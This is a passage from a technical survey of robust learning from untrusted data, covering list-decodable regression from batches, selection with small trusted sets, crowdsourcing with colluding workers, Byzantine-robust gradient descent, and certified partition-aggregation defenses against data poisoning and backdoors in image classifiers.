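Qiao and Valiant (2018) introduced learning from untrusted batches for discrete distributions, with an algorithm that took exponential time. Others soon reduced this to polynomial time, but all of this work assumed that most batches were genuine. Das, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, were the first to study regression from batches when most batches are not genuine.

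Let b be the number of examples in each batch. If b = 1, this is the original problem. If b is well above d, a single honest batch is enough to estimate the rule, and the learner only needs to compare the batches' estimates. The interesting cases lie in between. For example, a user of a film website may rate 50 films when the model has thousands of coefficients.

### How averaging within a batch reduces noise

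Das and colleagues work with gradients. For a guess w, the gradient of half the squared error on an example is (⟨w, x⟩ − y)x. Moving w a little in the opposite direction improves the fit to that example. For standard Gaussian attributes, the gradients of honest examples average w − ℓ*, so their average shows how far the guess is from the truth and in which direction.

Suppose that α = 0.2, σ = 0.5, and w is the least-squares fit to all the data, so the gradients of all the examples average zero. If w is a distance 1 from ℓ*, the mean of the honest gradients is a distance 1 from the overall mean. By the formula in the previous section, this gap adds a variance of at least 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the direction of the gap. But individual honest gradients already have a variance of 2.25 in that direction, of which 2 comes from the attributes and 0.25 from the label noise. A filter that allows for this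 much variance among honest gradients cannot detect the extra 0.25.

Averaging the gradients within each batch keeps the honest mean at 1 and divides the honest variance by b. With b = 100, the honest variance falls from 2.25 to 0.0225, and the standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.15. The 0.25 is now 11 times the honest variance, so the filter can detect that something is wrong and find the direction to examine. The two variances are equal at b = 9.

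When the guess is at distance D from ℓ*, the gap contributes 0.25D² and the honest variance is (2D² + σ²)/b. Both grow with D, and with eight or fewer examples per batch, the honest variance is larger however bad the guess is. This is why the method needs batches of at least order 1/α. With b = 100, the two are equal at D = 0.21σ, so the method can improve the guess to roughly that distance before it can no longer detect the outliers.

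### The algorithm of Das and colleagues

The algorithm combines this idea with the multifilter from the previous section:

1. Start with one cluster that contains all the batches at full weight.
2. Find a w at which the weighted average of the cluster's gradients is close to zero.
3. Find the direction in which the batch gradients vary most.
4. If the variance there exceeds what honest batches could produce by a factor of order log²(2/α), apply the multifilter, keep the resulting clusters whose weight is at least half of the honest share, and return to step 2 for each.
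5. Otherwise, add w to the list.

At least one final cluster keeps three quarters or more of the honest weight. That cluster's w has an error of order σ·log(2/α)/√(bα). The list has at most 4/α² entries, or 100 for α = 0.2. The proof requires b to be at least of order log²(2/α)/α, which, ignoring constants, is 27 examples per source for α = 0.2 and about 2,800 for α = 0.01. With batches this large, the error depends less on α than it does with single examples, where the best possible error is about σ/α.

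A few very large gradients can distort the measured variance of the honest batches, and the algorithm would then need at least order d² examples. Das and colleagues therefore cap the prediction error ⟨w, x⟩ − y at κ when computing gradients. With the cap, the algorithm needs about d/α² honest batches, up to logarithmic factors.

If the cap κ is too small, it hides the fact that w is far from ℓ*, and if it is too large, it has little effect. It should be of the same order as the distance between w and ℓ* plus a term for the noise. That distance is unknown, so the algorithm estimates it from the average absolute prediction error in each batch. If these averages vary too much between batches, dishonest batches may have distorted the estimate, so the algorithm applies the multifilter to the averages before it uses the gradients.

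### Smaller batches from higher moments

Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, reduce the required batch size by using more than the variance. They assume that the attributes are uncorrelated with variance 1, and that their higher moments have bounds with sum-of-squares proofs. For such attributes, the product yx averages ℓ*, so each honest batch provides a rough estimate of the rule. The algorithm improves these estimates in rounds:

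1. Start with a list that contains only the zero rule.
2. For each candidate on the list, subtract its predictions from the labels. The honest examples then follow a rule equal to the candidate's remaining error.
3. Average the product of the new label and x within each batch, and run a sum-of-squares algorithm for list-decodable mean estimation on these averages.
4. Add each of the resulting order 1/α corrections to the candidate.
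5. Shorten the list and return to step 2.

Each round at least halves the error of the best candidate, until the error is comparable to the noise. Without step 5, five corrections per candidate would produce almost ten million candidates after ten rounds.

To survive step 5, a candidate must fit nearly all the batches in some group better than every distant candidate does, and that group must be at least 90% as large as the set of honest batches. The candidate nearest the true rule survives because it fits honest batches better than distant candidates do. Two distant candidates cannot each fit the same batch better than the other, so their groups barely overlap. By the counting argument from the previous section, only order 1/α well-separated candidates can remain.

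If the algorithm uses moments up to an order proportional to k, the batch size must be of order k²α^(−6/k), and the error is of order kσα^(−3/k)/√b. The required batch size grows more slowly than 1/α only when k is above 6. For k = 12 and α = 0.01, the formula gives 1,440 examples per batch, compared with 2,800 for the method of Das and colleagues, so the unstated constants could easily change which method needs fewer. At α = 10⁻⁶, the batch sizes are 144,000 and about 200 million.

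The drawback is that the proof's bound on the number of batches contains the factor (4kd)^(8k), which is about 10³⁵³ for 100 attributes and k = 12. As with the single-example algorithms, "polynomial time" here means polynomial for a fixed k and does not imply that the method is practical to run. Neither batch paper reports experiments in its main text, so it is unknown how well either method would work on real sources.

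The table compares the guarantees for regression, omitting constant factors. The running times for single examples apply when the accuracy is fixed at 1/4 and the noise is low enough.

| Method | Batch size b | Error | List length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karmalkar and colleagues | 1 | σ/α | 1/α | (d/α)^O(1/α⁸) |
| Raghavendra and Yau | 1 | σ/α^(3/2) | (1/α)^O(log(1/α)) | d^O(1/α⁸)·(1/α)^log(1/α) |
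| Exhaustive method in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* | 1 | (σ/α)√log(1/α) | 1/α | not efficient |
| Das and colleagues | log²(2/α)/α | σ·log(2/α)/√(bα) | 1/α² | polynomial in d, b and 1/α |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2025 | k²α^(−6/k) | kσα^(−3/k)/√b | 1/α | polynomial for fixed k |

### How small the batches can be

Diakonikolas and colleagues can handle batches as small as order log²(1/α) by letting k grow as α shrinks, but the running time then becomes quasi-polynomial. They also give evidence that an algorithm as fast as theirs could not work with far fewer than log(1/α) examples per batch.

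The reason is that anyone can group single examples into artificial batches. If 20% of single examples are inliers, a random group of three contains only inliers with probability 0.8%. An algorithm for batches of three with α = 0.008 would also solve the single-example problem with α = 0.2. In general, learning from batches of size b, a fraction α of which are honest, is at least as hard as learning from single examples, a fraction α^(1/b) of which are inliers. If b is much smaller than log(1/α), then α^(1/b) is still small, and the statistical query lower bound applies.

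Batches can be smaller when no source is corrupt. *Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (2023) studies this case, with sources that belong to several subpopulations, each with its own rule. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, most batches need only two examples, as long as a smaller number of batches have about 1/√α, up to logarithmic factors. For α = 0.01, these larger batches have about 10 examples, while the gradient method needs 100 or more. The paper leaves corrupt batches to future work.

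Batches also make the finished list easier to use. Das and colleagues suggest holding back a few examples from a source and checking which candidate fits them best. With σ = 0.5, the right rule has an average squared error of 0.25 on the held-back examples, while a rule at a distance of 1 averages 1.25, so a modest number of examples is usually enough to tell them apart. This works well when the sources are different types of users and the aim is to predict each user's behaviour. It does not show which sources are honest, because a dishonest source's examples will best fit the rule that its owner made up.

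## Choosing the right answer with a small trusted set

Outliers can support a false candidate as strongly as the inliers support the true one, so the learner needs a small trusted set to pick the true candidate from the list.

### Pairwise tests

Chen and colleagues give a short proof for Gaussian inliers with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. They assume that the right one of m candidates lies within ε of the true mean. The learner then compares the candidates two at a time.

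1. Take two candidates at least 4ε apart and project the trusted points onto the line through them.
2. Average the projections. The candidate on the same side of the midpoint as this average wins.
3. Repeat for every such pair and return any candidate that never loses.

When a test includes the right candidate, the midpoint is at least 2ε from that candidate and the true mean is at most ε from it, so the true mean is on the correct side of the midpoint by a margin of at least ε. A single trusted point has a standard deviation of 1 along the line, which can easily be larger than the margin. The average of N trusted points has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which falls below ε only when N exceeds 1/ε².

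The list length enters because every additional candidate gives the right one another chance to lose by bad luck. The average lands on the wrong side in a given test with probability at most ½·exp(−Nε²/2), and the right candidate faces at most m − 1 tests. It therefore wins all of them with probability at least 1 − δ if

N = 2·log(m/(2δ))/ε²

Any candidate at least 4ε from the right one has lost to it, so the returned candidate is less than 5ε from the true mean, whatever the results of tests between two wrong candidates.

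Suppose there are m = 10 candidates in 10,000 dimensions, every two are at least 4 apart, and the right one is within 1 of the true mean. There are 45 tests, nine of which involve the right candidate. With ten trusted points, the margin of 1 is about 3.2 standard deviations of their average along the line being tested. Each of the nine tests fails with probability at most 0.08%, so the right candidate wins all nine with probability at least 99.3%. The average of the same ten points would be about 32 away from the true mean.

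The table gives the number of trusted points needed for a 99% chance of success, calculated from exact normal probabilities. The last row gives the number needed for a plain average to have a typical error of ε in 10,000 dimensions.

| Candidates | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 940 |
| 1,000 | 19 | about 1,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 32 | about 3,200 |
| No list, plain average | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

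For candidates a fixed distance apart, the number of trusted points needed grows only as log m, as Charikar and colleagues expected. In one dimension it does not grow with m, because a candidate that beats its nearest neighbour on each side also beats all the candidates beyond them.

Higher accuracy requires more trusted points because it also requires a longer list. For the lists of Chen and colleagues, log m is of order log²(1/α)/ε², so the number of trusted points is of order log²(1/α)/ε⁴. This number does not depend on the dimension, but halving the error multiplies it by 16, compared with four for a plain average. At α = 0.2 and d = 10,000, ignoring constants, choosing from the list takes fewer trusted points than a plain average only for errors above about 0.016.

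It is unclear whether a better method exists. According to Chen and colleagues, *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) posed the best achievable error in semi-verified learning as an open question. In that paper's more general model, each data point has its own corruption rate, since a source's past performance often indicates how far to trust it. Semi-verified learning is the case where the rate is zero for the trusted points and 1 − α for the rest.

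### When the trusted set misleads

The tests select the candidate that best fits the population the trusted points come from. If that population differs from the inliers, its mean may be closer to a wrong candidate. In the example with m = 10, a shift of slightly more than 1 towards a wrong candidate can be enough to cause this, and collecting more trusted points from the same population then makes the wrong choice more likely.

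Even one fake among the trusted points can shift their average toward a wrong candidate. If one of the ten points lies 100 away in that candidate's direction, it moves the average by 10. Using the median of the projections instead of their average would limit this effect if most of the trusted points are genuine.

The adversary also must not see the trusted points before choosing the outliers. If he saw ten trusted points in 10,000 dimensions, he could place a false cluster around their average, which would be about 32 from the true mean. The centre of that cluster would then win every test, because no other candidate would be as close to the average.

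Choosing is also difficult when the candidates are classifiers that disagree only on rare inputs. If two classifiers differ on 0.1% of inputs, a random trusted set needs about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of containing one on which they differ. If they differ only on inputs with a secret mark that an attacker adds, ordinary trusted examples cannot distinguish them. The choice between them hardly affects average accuracy, but it may determine whether the attack succeeds.

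### Ratings from a reliable minority

In crowdsourcing, a manager can usually check a few items personally. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) considers n workers who rate n items, such as essays in an online course, on a scale from 0 to 1. At least αn workers are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable workers behave. The manager wants to find the best β fraction of the items.

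1. Each worker rates about k randomly chosen items.
2. For each worker, an algorithm estimates which items that worker would place in the top share β, including items the worker never saw.
3. The manager rates about k₀ random items after all the workers have finished, so that no worker can react to these ratings.
4. The algorithm scores each worker's estimated selection by the manager's ratings of the items in it. It averages the αn selections with the highest scores and rounds the result to a definite set of items.

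In a large collection, two workers will almost never have rated the same item, so step 2 cannot compare workers directly. The algorithm instead uses a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item. Reliable workers would choose nearly the same items, so their complete rows would be almost identical. The algorithm solves a convex program to find selections that fit the observed ratings while limiting the table's nuclear norm, a convex substitute for the number of independent patterns in the rows. This lets it combine scattered ratings from workers who agree.

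Each row may select at most a fraction β of the items. Without this limit, a spammer could give half of the items the highest rating and the rest the lowest, and would have more influence than an honest worker who rates only 10% of the items highly.

The number of ratings per worker does not grow with n because the numbers of workers and items increase together. If both double, each item still receives about k ratings, about αk of them from reliable workers. The manager's workload also stays constant because the task is again to choose from a short list. At most 1/α separate groups can contain αn workers each, and the manager can find the group that agrees with them by rating a few items. The manager's ratings are necessary when α is below 1/2 because dishonest workers could copy the reliable workers' ratings but shuffle which items they apply to.

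Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, with probability 99%, the selected items are on average at most ε worse than the best ones if each worker rates k items and the manager rates k₀, where k is of order 1/(βα³ε⁴) and k₀ is of order log(1/(αβε))/(βε²). For α = β = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 6.25 million ratings from each worker and about 2,800 from the manager, so with these numbers the theorem applies only to collections of more than six million items.

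The manager's share is close to the minimum, which is of order 1/(βε²), or 500 here. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the workers' share is far from optimal, and suggest that order log(1/α)/(min(α, β)·ε²), or about 800, might be enough. It was an open question whether any method could achieve this against colluding workers.

Reliable workers do not have to use the scale in the same way, as long as they rank clearly better items higher. But less accurate workers make the task much harder. Suppose items are either good or bad and a reliable worker is right 60% of the time. The expected ratings of good and bad items then differ by only 0.2 instead of 1, which triples the error bound. Since k grows as 1/ε⁴, restoring the original accuracy takes 81 times as many ratings per worker.

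### A few answers from each of very many reviewers

Each person can do far less work if the number of people is enormous. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study n yes/no questions and reviewers who each answer r of them, chosen at random. A share α of the reviewers are good, and each of their answers is wrong with probability at most p. The learner also knows the correct answers to a fixed number of random questions. These are enough to recover nearly all the answers if

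α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

If each reviewer answers ten questions and good reviewers make no mistakes, it is enough for one reviewer in 1,023 to be good. If good reviewers get 10% of answers wrong, the threshold rises to about one in 357.

A set of r questions has 2^r possible combinations of answers. Among the reviewers who saw that set, a share of at least α(1 − p)^r gives the correct combination, and the condition makes this share larger than 1/2^r. The learner can therefore reject every combination with a share of 1/2^r or less. There is always at least one to reject, because the shares add up to 1 and the correct combination has more than the average share of 1/2^r.

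For example, let r = 2, α = 0.3 and p = 0, and suppose that 100 reviewers answered the same two questions, whose correct answers are yes and no. The 30 good reviewers all reply yes–no. The other 70 can give 26 votes each to yes–yes and no–yes, but this leaves only 18 for no–no, which the learner rejects. If α were 0.25, the bad reviewers could give 25 votes to each of the three wrong combinations, and the replies would contain no information about which combination is correct.

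Rejecting one of the four combinations of answers to two questions links those answers. If no–no is impossible, a "no" to either question implies a "yes" to the other. For any question, at least one of its two answers determines the answers to at least half of the remaining questions. Meister and Valiant call this the optimistic answer, and the algorithm for r = 2 uses it as follows.

1. Guess that every question has its other, pessimistic answer.
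2. Compare this guess with a random sample of the verified answers.
3. If they all agree, the guess is right for nearly all questions, so return it.
4. If one disagrees, that question has its optimistic answer. Fill in the half or more of the answers that follow from it, and repeat with the remaining questions.

For larger r, the algorithm applies the same idea to groups of questions and reduces the group size one step at a time. It needs about 4^r·log(1/δ)/ε verified answers, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep the share of wrong answers at or below ε with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 2,900 verified answers when r = 3 and 48 million when r = 10. A slower method needs about (r·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, which is 115 when r = 3 and 276 when r = 10, but its running time is at least of order n^r.

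These numbers do not depend on n because the rejected combinations leave only a limited number of substantially different solutions. But the number of reviewers must be of order n^r so that every group of r questions receives enough replies. With 1,000 questions and r = 3, this requires on the order of a billion reviewers. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues needs only as many workers as items, but each worker must give far more ratings.

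Some errors always remain. Suppose that for every three questions, the learner can reject only the combination in which all three answers are "no". With 1,000 questions, more than 500,000 solutions fit, each with at most two "no" answers. If the correct solution has two, a random check of 100 questions would probably miss both. Meister and Valiant conclude that exact recovery can require verifying a fixed proportion of the questions.

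The good reviewers can be any group of interest, not just the honest ones. A company with old survey data could hire a few students to answer a fixed number of questions, then extract the preferences of all the students in the survey, even if nobody recorded which respondents were students.

### Training with mostly malicious workers

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to many workers, and each returns a gradient averaged over its own b examples. Malicious workers can return anything. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows a majority of workers to be malicious if the server has N clean examples that the attacker has not seen.

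The server could make a list of candidate gradients at every training step and use the clean examples to choose one. Liu and colleagues instead combine the two sources of data direction by direction:

1. Discard extremely long gradients, then find the p directions in which the remaining ones vary most.
2. If the variance is above a threshold λ in all p directions, score each gradient by its squared distance from the mean in those directions, relative to the variance there. Remove gradients at random, with probabilities proportional to their scores, and return to finding the p directions.
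3. Otherwise, take the gradient from the clean examples in those p directions and the average of the remaining workers' gradients in all the others.

The centres of five equal clusters differ in at most four independent directions, so when p is greater than four, the filter can leave all five in place without identifying the honest one. The algorithm then uses the clean examples to find the honest gradient within those few directions.

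This makes much better use of the clean examples. If σ bounds the standard deviation of a single example's gradient in any direction, the clean gradient's error is at most about σ√(d/N) over all d directions, but only about σ√(p/N) over the p selected ones. With N = 50, d = 10,000 and p = 41, these bounds are about 14σ and 0.9σ.

The proof requires p to be larger than 8/α, which is 40 when α = 0.2. The scores add up to p times the number of gradients. If the honest gradients lie far from the overall mean, they also increase the variance that the scores are divided by, so their distance accounts for at most 1/p of the total score. With p above 40, honest gradients therefore make up less than about 2.5% of those removed, apart from a small contribution from the variation among honest workers. Since they start as 20% of the data, the filter tends to increase their share.

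When the number of workers is at least of order d/α, the error of the combined gradient is at most of order

(σ/√α)·(1/√N + 1/√b)

This bound assumes that the attacker adds malicious workers to the honest ones. If he can choose which honest workers to replace, 1/√b becomes 1/√(αb). For α = 0.2, N = 50 and b = 100, the bound is about 0.54σ in the first case and 0.82σ in the second, ignoring constants. Neither bound grows with the dimension d, whereas the error of Zeno, an earlier method that also uses clean data, grows as √d. Recruiting more workers does not reduce the bound, because the number of malicious workers increases in proportion.

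Liu and colleagues prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor if the dimension is large enough and the gradients are known only to have bounded variance. So the open question is the best achievable error for inliers with more structure, such as Gaussians. Their theorem for complete training runs also requires a strongly convex loss, although they say the analysis extends to other losses.

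In the experiments, 500 workers shared the training data and the server had 50 clean examples. Malicious workers sent either random noise or their true gradient with its sign reversed. The baselines were Zeno, training on the clean examples alone, and a filter that keeps the gradients closest to the one computed on the clean examples.

| Task | 80% malicious | 20% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 20 coefficients | About the same as earlier methods | Comparable or better |
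| Linear regression, 50 coefficients | Begins to outperform them | Comparable or better |
| Linear regression, 100 coefficients | Clearer advantage | Comparable or better |
| Handwritten digits, small neural network | Generally better | Slightly better |

The advantage grows with the number of coefficients, which agrees with the theory, but the experimental settings do not satisfy the theory's conditions. Liu and colleagues used p = 5 with 80% malicious workers, where the theorem requires p above 40, and p = 2 with 20%, where it requires p above 10. The digit network has about 25,000 parameters, so a number of workers of order d/α would be roughly 127,000, but the experiment used 500.

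The attacks were also fairly easy to handle. Reversed gradients form a single false cluster, which differs from the honest one in only one direction. Random noise has a mean of zero, so it mainly shrinks the average and does not steer the model towards a chosen goal. A harder test would use several coordinated groups of malicious workers, each as large and consistent as the honest group. The results for 80% malicious workers show that the combination can work, but they are weak evidence about the worst case that the theorem covers.

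### SafeNet and the limits of filtering before a vote

Hospitals or banks may want to train a model together without revealing their records. Secure multiparty computation allows this by splitting each record into secret shares that several servers process jointly, but the servers then cannot examine the data for poisoned records. Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) show in *SafeNet* that an attacker who controls one of 20 data owners can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify any input that carries a particular mark. The backdoor worked every time. A different attack, aimed at a few specific test inputs, succeeded more than 83% of the time.

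Their system, SafeNet, keeps each owner's influence separate:

1. Each owner sets aside some validation data, trains a model on the rest, and sends both the model and the validation data to the servers in secret-shared form.
2. The servers test every model on the combined validation data and remove those whose accuracy is below a threshold.
3. The remaining models vote on each new input.

An attacker who controls t owners can therefore corrupt at most t votes. In the experiments, SafeNet greatly reduced the success of backdoor attacks and withstood attackers who controlled up to nine of the 20 owners. Training locally also saves a lot of encrypted computation. For one neural network, SafeNet trained 39 times as fast as an existing four-server system and needed 36 times less communication.

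Nine is the largest minority of 20 models, but a vote with nine corrupted models is reliable only if the honest models agree. Suppose there are two classes and all nine corrupted models vote for the wrong one. If one of the 11 honest models also makes a mistake, the vote is tied at ten to ten. If each honest model is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all 11 are right on only 57% of inputs. With five corrupted models, the vote is still correct when up to four of the 15 honest ones are wrong, so it is correct more than 99.9% of the time.

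The filter could help with more corrupted models if they were obviously bad. If 12 of the 20 models gave random answers and the servers had trustworthy validation data, removing them would leave only honest models. But SafeNet's validation data come from the same owners as the models. If 12 owners are malicious and all 20 contribute equal amounts, the malicious owners supply 60% of the validation data and can label it so that the honest models appear inaccurate. The filter can also turn an honest majority into a minority. If 11 models are honest and nine are corrupted, removing three honest models that had too little training data leaves eight honest models and nine corrupted ones.

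A trusted validation set would prevent malicious owners from distorting the accuracy scores, but it would not detect a well-made backdoor. If 12 of the 20 models are backdoored, they can be as accurate as the other eight on ordinary inputs, so all 20 pass the filter. When an input carries the attacker's mark, the vote is 12 to 8 for the wrong class.

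## Training classifiers on disjoint shards and taking a vote

When only a few examples are bad, splitting the data can protect a single answer from them, so the learner needs neither a list nor a trusted set. The simplest such method is median-of-means, which estimates an average by dividing the points into k blocks, averaging each block, and returning the median of the k averages. Suppose 10,000 points with a standard deviation of 1 are divided into 100 blocks of 100, so each block average has a standard error of 0.1. A single outlier of one million would move the ordinary mean by 100, but it corrupts only one block average, so the median hardly moves.

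As with any median, the guarantee holds only if more than half of the blocks are clean. Fifty outliers, one in each of 50 blocks, are enough to void the guarantee, although they are only 0.5% of the points.

### From averages to classifiers

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, apply the same idea to neural networks, with classifiers in place of the block averages and a vote in place of the median:

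1. Compute a number from each training example with a fixed hash function, and use the remainder after division by k to assign the example to one of k shards. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Train one classifier on each shard, without using any other shard.
3. Show a new input to all k classifiers and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one that comes first in a fixed order.

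Training on an unchanged shard must always produce the same classifier, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard and fix the random seed.

### The certificate

Adding or removing one training example changes one shard, and so at most one vote. The worst change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. If the winning class c has n_c votes, the prediction therefore survives any attack of up to

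ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋

additions and removals. The maximum is over all other classes c′, and t_c′ is 1 if c′ would win a tie against c and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 classifiers give 130 votes to "cat", 60 to "dog" and 60 to other classes, and "cat" comes before "dog" in the fixed order. If 35 votes change from "cat" to "dog", the two tie at 95 and "cat" still wins, so the certificate is 35. If "dog" had the 130 votes and "cat" the 60, the certificate would be 34, because "cat" would win the tie.

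Altering an image counts as two changes, because the image can move to a different shard and affect both the old shard and the new one. A certificate of 35 therefore covers 35 added images but only 17 altered ones. The calculation assumes that every bad example lands in a separate shard, so the certificate holds even if an attacker can predict the hash function.

### Results on digits and photographs

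Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The last column of the table gives the largest number of additions and removals for which at least half of the test images are certain to be classified correctly.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
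|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Voting recovers much of the accuracy that each classifier loses from training on so little data. With 3,000 shards, each digit classifier is wrong about half the time, but the mistakes are spread over nine wrong digits, so the right digit usually gets the most votes. Photographs are harder to learn from a few examples, and with 1,000 shards the vote is right on fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images even without an attack, so there is no median certificate.

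More shards raise the largest possible certificate but lower the accuracy, so the best number depends on the size of the attack. Wang, Levine and Feizi repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022). With 50 shards, which can certify a prediction against at most 25 changes, 46.4% of test images were correctly classified and certified against ten changes, and 19.4% against 20. With 250 shards, the figures were 44.3% for ten changes, 34.0% for 20 and 13.6% for 50.

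These percentages are somewhat pessimistic because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of changes for every test image, when a real attacker has to make one set of changes for all of them. For 50 shards and a single change, Wang and colleagues calculated that 67.9% of the images were certified individually, but no single change could reduce the overall accuracy below 68.8%.

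### When only the labels can be wrong

The method works much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. In that case, Levine and Feizi learn a general description of images from all the images without using their labels, so the attacker cannot influence it. They use the labels in each shard only to train a simple classifier on top of it. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this raises the accuracy of a single classifier from 23.2% to 75.8% and the accuracy of the vote from 44.5% to 89.0%. The median certificate is 392 changed labels, compared with 175 for the best earlier method.

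### Finite Aggregation

Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, obtains larger certificates by using each example to train several classifiers. It splits the data into kd small buckets and copies each bucket into d of kd training sets. With k = 50 and d = 16, there are 800 classifiers. Each still learns from about 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and each image is in 16 training sets.

One bad image can now change 16 votes out of 800, the same share as one in 50. But the certificate can take into account how the 16 classifiers that share a bucket vote. If nine of them vote for "cat", four for "dog" and three for other classes, an attacker who controls all 16 can reduce the lead of "cat" over "dog" by 2 × 9 + 3 = 21 votes, instead of the 32 possible if all 16 had voted for "cat". The certificate adds up the reductions from the most harmful buckets until the total exceeds the lead. With a lead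 of 210 votes, it would cover six bad images if each of these buckets could reduce the lead by 32 votes, and eight if each could reduce it by 26.

The method increased the certified share by up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on a set of German traffic signs, with about the same accuracy on clean data. It requires d times as much training, and the largest gains needed d = 32. The certificate is still at most k/2, because when the vote is unanimous, changing a bucket can reduce the lead of kd votes by the full 2d.

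### Run-Off Election

In an ordinary vote, classifiers that choose neither of the two leading classes don't affect the gap between them. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round between these two classes. Each classifier computes a score for every class, so those that first voted for another class can now vote for whichever of the two they score higher.

Suppose "cat" has 100 of 250 votes, "dog" has 80, "deer" has 40 and "frog" has 30. The ordinary certificate is ten. If 50 of the 70 remaining classifiers prefer "cat" to "dog", the second round ends 150 to 100, and reversing that result takes 26 changes. An attacker could also eliminate "cat" in the first round by lifting both "dog" and "deer" above it, which takes 31 changes, or replace "dog" in the second round with a class that does better against "cat". The certificate is one less than the fewest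 changes any of these attacks needs, so it is 25 if replacing "dog" takes at least 26.

The run-off needs no extra training. Added to ordinary partition aggregation, it increased the certified share by up to 4.7 points on MNIST, 3.1 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on traffic signs. For large attacks, it can beat Finite Aggregation with a fraction of the training time. With k = 250 on CIFAR-10, training took about three hours, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16. For very small attacks, the run-off can slightly reduce the certified share, because it also counts classifiers whose outputs carry little information about the right class.

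Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but little of it comes from the run-off. The version with this gain trains d models on every shard with different random seeds and averages their scores, and the run-off adds at most 3.7 points to it. The following table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

| Method | Training cost | Certified, 10 changes | Certified, 20 changes |
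|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation | 1 | 46.4% | 19.4% |
| Finite Aggregation | 32 | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 32 | 52.6% | 22.0% |
| 16 models per shard with run-off | 16 | 52.7% | 27.5% |
| 32 models per shard with run-off | 32 | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The 27-point jump between the last two rows is odd. It comes from a single setting and may not carry over to others. On traffic signs with 50 shards, going from 16 to 32 models per shard raised the certified share for 20 changes only from 58.0% to 58.4%.

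### Cost and accuracy on ImageNet

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tests partition aggregation on a larger problem, a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. To limit computation, Wang and Feizi divided the width of each network by √k. A network's computation grows roughly with the square of its width, so k narrow networks should take about as long to run as one full-width network.

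| Shards | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Accuracy | Largest possible certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 52.5% | none |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 35.9% | 1 |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds | 32.1% | 2 |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 26.0% | 3 |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds | 23.6% | 4 |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 18.3% | 8 |

Training was faster than for a single network, but classification was up to six times slower because the networks were not wide enough for the full saving. The larger problem is accuracy, which falls by almost 17 points with 3 shards and by 34 points with 16. Three shards can protect a prediction against at most one bad image, and 16 against at most eight, or 0.0006% of the data. The loss of accuracy is smaller on easier tasks. If a prediction counts as correct whenever the right class is among the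 top 100, accuracy falls only from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 shards.

Wang and Feizi suggest estimating how many shards a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of examples a classifier needs to reach the desired accuracy. One can find the number of examples needed with little compute by training a single model on a small part of the data.

The vote also resisted some attacks far larger than its certificates covered. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by putting a black square on some of the training images and giving them all the same wrong label. When they put a single-pixel square on 3,843 images (0.3% of the data), the attack worked on 80.9% of test images against one network but on only 2.1% against a vote over 16 shards. Each shard contained about 240 of the marked images, apparently too few for a network to learn such a faint pattern. When they put a square of 16 by 16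 pixels on the same number of images, the attack worked on 99.6% of test images even against 16 shards. The vote therefore gives this extra protection only against backdoors that are hard to learn, and an attacker can choose an easier one.

### Whether more shards make a classifier more robust

The certificates assume that a single bad example can change a classifier's vote, which is usually far too cautious for a classifier trained on thousands of images. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change in each shard to move its vote to each other class. It then finds the fewest label changes that alter the overall result, which is a version of the knapsack problem and takes polynomial time.

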